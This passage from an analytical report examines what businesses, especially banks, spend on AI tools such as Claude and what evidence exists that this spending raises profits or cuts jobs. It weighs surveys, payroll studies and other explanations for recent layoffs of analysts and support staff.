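| Codex: $1 billion a year | January 2026 | Sacra's estimate |
| Coding: 51% of companies' generative AI use | – | Menlo Ventures' estimate |

These figures show much higher spending per heavy user for coding than for other uses, but they aren't enough to reliably split revenue between the two.

A user's bill mainly reflects how much computing she uses, so a small bill doesn't mean she gains little. An agent that reads a whole software project and reruns its tests all afternoon uses far more computing than one that drafts a client letter, although the letter might keep a $5 million account at the bank. If a wealth manager's time costs $70 an hour, a $75 monthly bill pays for itself once Claude saves her 65 minutes that month.

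Large bills can also be a poor measure of what AI is worth to a company, because the company may not have meant to spend that much. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), a consultant says that one client accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a single month. That account is second-hand, but a discussion in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* describes the same problem on a smaller scale, with companies surprised that their spending had gone from nothing to $10 million because it depended on what individual developers did.

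### Finance as a customer

All ten of the largest banks in the Fortune 500 are Anthropic customers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Eyes $40 Trillion Market as Revenue Surges Ahead of IPO* (2026). That disclosed figure doesn't show how much each bank spends or which departments spend it. Goldman now largely limits coding tools to engineers and quantitative specialists, so a big bank's bill could come mostly from its software teams.

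Anthropic sells products meant for the rest of the bank. Claude works inside Excel and PowerPoint and connects to financial-data services, and Sacra gives the example of an analyst who has it collect company data, update a model and prepare the investment presentation. Consulting firms sell larger projects. PwC, which sells such projects, reports that one of them cut an underwriting process from ten weeks to ten days. That's a big improvement in elapsed time for a customer waiting for an answer, but the staff may have saved few hours if files spent most of the ten weeks waiting in queues.

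There is better evidence that use is growing. In the prospectus, Anthropic says that Cowork, its agent for office tasks, spread faster than Claude Code had at the same stage. But Claude Code started in February 2025, when Anthropic was a much smaller company. Cowork started in January 2026 with far more customers to sell to, so it could have spread faster even if it were less useful.

Anthropic also reports net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that for every $100 its customers spent a year ago, those same customers now spend about $900. The figure excludes individual subscribers. The number of customers paying at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to more than 11,900.

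Fried (2026) notes in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* that many of these customers pay by usage, without multi-year contracts. Because they could leave next month, their growing use is better evidence that they find the product useful than a renewal under a long contract would be, but it is also less secure revenue. Since the retention figure covers all uses, the growth could be mostly in coding.

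Companies can also afford to keep paying for AI without knowing the returns, and their finance directors may well put off measuring them. Fried reports that half of the Fortune 500 pay Anthropic $100,000 a year, but that in the third quarter those customers spent less than 0.1% of their total expenses on Anthropic. For a company with expenses of $20 billion a year, that is under $20 million.

### What customers report

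In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported that AI had any effect on their operating profit, the same share as before. Even a small effect would count, so it's striking that the share didn't rise during a year in which the models improved so much. But companies could still be gaining more from AI, because the share would stay the same if the same 37% went from gaining 0.5% to gaining 3%.

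For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026) surveyed a more representative group of almost 6,000 senior executives in the US, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of the firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on either employment or productivity over the previous three years. Over the next three years, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and reduce employment by 0.7%. These figures are averages across all industries, and the survey was conducted too early to show much about the agents of late 2026.

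Other studies link AI use to official records instead of relying on opinions. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) matched surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations, including accountants and financial advisers, to government data on pay and hours. Workers who used chatbots said they saved about 3% of their time on average, but the records showed no change in earnings or hours, and the estimates rule out an average effect of more than 1%. This is good evidence that small time savings don't quickly raise pay. But the data end in 2024 and cover chatbots, which did far less on their own than today's agents.

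*Artificial Intelligence, Firm Growth, and Product Innovation* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, 2024) looked at US companies that hired AI specialists in the 2010s. Those companies grew faster in sales, staff and market value, mainly because they developed more new products, but they didn't produce noticeably more per worker. The AI was of an older kind, and companies may have hired specialists because they already expected to grow. Still, the findings suggest that anyone who looks only for lower costs could miss other benefits. For example, a bank might use agents to advise clients whose accounts are too small for a human adviser, which would bring in new revenue with much the same staff.

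### Why profits may lag, and why surveys may be wrong

A company usually pays for AI before it gains from it. Suppose a bank spends $20 million in the first year on tools, training and cleaning up its data, and $10 million in each of the next two years. The savings are $5 million, then $12 million, then $25 million. Profit is therefore $15 million lower in the first year, $2 million higher in the second and $15 million higher in the third. Someone surveyed after the first year would call the project a failure, even though it pays for itself by the end of the third.

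Even a real gain may be too small to see in a bank's results. Suppose a bank has annual costs of $10 billion, half of them pay. If AI saves a third of the staff 3% of their time, and the bank turns all of that into lower pay costs, it saves $50 million, or 0.5% of its costs. Bonuses can easily vary by more than that from one year to the next, and a change in interest rates can move a bank's revenue by far more.

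Executives who answer surveys can overstate or understate the gains from AI. Someone who championed an expensive AI project has a reason to conclude that it worked. But executives may not notice gains spread thinly across thousands of employees, and those in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues used AI themselves for only about an hour and a half a week. Executives may also report "no effect" when the gain went to their clients as faster answers or lower fees.

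Some of the savings may have little to do with staff. O'Laughlin and colleagues report that Claude Code has replaced much of their own firm's use of Microsoft's Office 365, and they expect agents to undercut software sold per user. If a bank replaces a $5 million software contract with $3 million of agent use, it saves $2 million even if nobody works faster. That saving should show up in a survey about AI's effect on profit, but not in one about productivity.

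### Fewer juniors, and cuts in support work

Banks have been more definite about jobs than about profits. In October 2026 Barclays announced that it would cut 5,000 jobs, about 5% of its workforce, and said that 1,000 had already gone. *AI is coming for bankers* (Cameron, 2026) reports that 60% of the cuts will fall on support functions, which the bank explained as "fewer developers as AI makes our people more productive". This is one of the clearest cases of a bank cutting jobs because of AI, and it largely concerns programmers. It is evidence that coding agents affect coding jobs, but provides little evidence on whether the gains transfer to analysts.

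Barclays expects £1.1 billion of gross efficiency savings next year. Divided among 5,000 jobs, that would be £220,000 each, much more than most support jobs cost, so the total presumably includes other savings. The figure is before subtracting what the bank spends to achieve the savings.

Standard Chartered announced large cuts earlier in the year, which shocked the sector, according to Norman's *From mild to wild* (2026). The bank's chief executive, Bill Winters, said it was in some cases replacing "lower-value human capital" with investment, and later apologised. Remarks like this have left bank staff uneasy, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Workers Feel Unmoored as CEOs Talk AI-Related Cuts* (2026).

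Operations staff are in the weakest position. Toulon (2026), in *AI’s impact on operations has been brutally efficient*, points out that their work is unusually procedural, and quotes a JPMorgan executive who in 2025 placed the operations team "at the tip of the spear" in using AI. Banks also report that agents have advanced furthest in operations.

For analysts, the effect so far is mostly on hiring. Crosman (2026) reports in *AI is starting to replace humans in operations, analyst jobs* that banks have frozen hiring in some areas as they deploy AI. Debasish Patnaik, a senior partner in McKinsey's AI consultancy, says banks are cutting their intake of junior analysts by up to two-thirds, according to a June 2026 Bloomberg report relayed by 华尔街见闻. Two-thirds is the largest cut, so the typical one may be much smaller, and Patnaik's firm sells advice on AI.

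A bank can shrink a team sharply without layoffs by hiring fewer people. If it hires 300 analysts a year and each stays for three years, it has 900. If it then hires only 100 a year, the number falls to 700 after one year, 500 after two and 300 after three. Firms that adopted GitHub Copilot cut hiring rather than existing staff.

Other banks are still recruiting. Bank of America said it would take on 2,000 summer interns and 2,000 new full-time staff in June, while keeping its total headcount flat and using AI to get more done. Patnaik doesn't expect banks to stop hiring graduates, because junior analysts go on to become managing directors, whose judgement is hard to hire from outside.

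The Business Times' *AI turns coders, lawyers and analysts into ghosts of London's past* (2026) reports that City of London job postings for corporate lawyers, software developers, management consultants and digital marketing managers each fell from hundreds to double digits. Language models can help with much of the work in all four professions. But demand for these jobs also depends on companies' willingness to spend on deals and projects, so a weak economy could produce the same pattern.

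### What else could explain the cuts

Employers' own explanations for job cuts aren't very reliable. By September, US employers had cited AI in 21% of the job cuts they announced, more often than any other reason in 2026, according to figures Cameron cites from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. Blaming AI lets a company sound modern to investors instead of admitting that it hired too many people, which would make it sound badly run. Some observers suspect banks of doing this, as 赵 reports in *替代低价值人力资本"！华尔街AI化提速，应届毕业生与AI抢饭碗* ("Wall Street speeds up its shift to AI as graduates compete with it for jobs"). But after the reaction to Winters' remark, other bank executives may prefer not to mention AI even when it is the cause.

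Payroll records are better evidence because they don't depend on what employers say. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses records from ADP, a large US payroll company. It found that since late 2022, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to those in less exposed work, while employment among older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The comparison controls for anything that affects a whole firm, such as a general hiring freeze, but something other than AI that particularly affected young people in exposed jobs could still explain the fall. Software developers and customer-service staff are prominent examples in the study, so the 13% isn't an estimate for junior bankers.

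The main objection is timing. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, the source of the exposure scores for the three bank jobs, argues that the decline came first. The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. Higher rates make it more expensive to borrow for a merger or a new project, which reduces work for both bankers and programmers. Both groups had also just had a hiring boom in 2021, a record year for mergers.

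Each explanation should leave different traces in a bank's records:

| Cause | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| AI | Fewer people in tasks the agents took over, with as much work finished as before |
| Interest rates and fewer deals | Less work finished, and hiring that recovers when deals do |
| Earlier over-hiring | The largest cuts at banks that grew most in 2021 |
| Offshoring | Falling numbers in London or New York and rising numbers in cheaper cities |

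Suppose a bank cuts its London analysts from 100 to 70 while its Mumbai team grows from 50 to 70. The bank then has only ten fewer analysts in total. If the amount of deal work also fell by 5%, that would account for seven or eight of the ten. AI would explain two or three at most, even if the bank attributed all 30 London job cuts to it. Banks have these numbers by city and by task, but announcements such as Barclays' usually give one worldwide total.

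Work created by the AI boom can also hide job losses. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley among the banks handling the share sale. If such a sale raised $50 billion and the banks charged 1%, they would share $500 million in fees and need analysts to do the work. A bank could therefore report higher revenue and steady hiring because of AI companies' share sales, even if its own agents earned it nothing that year.
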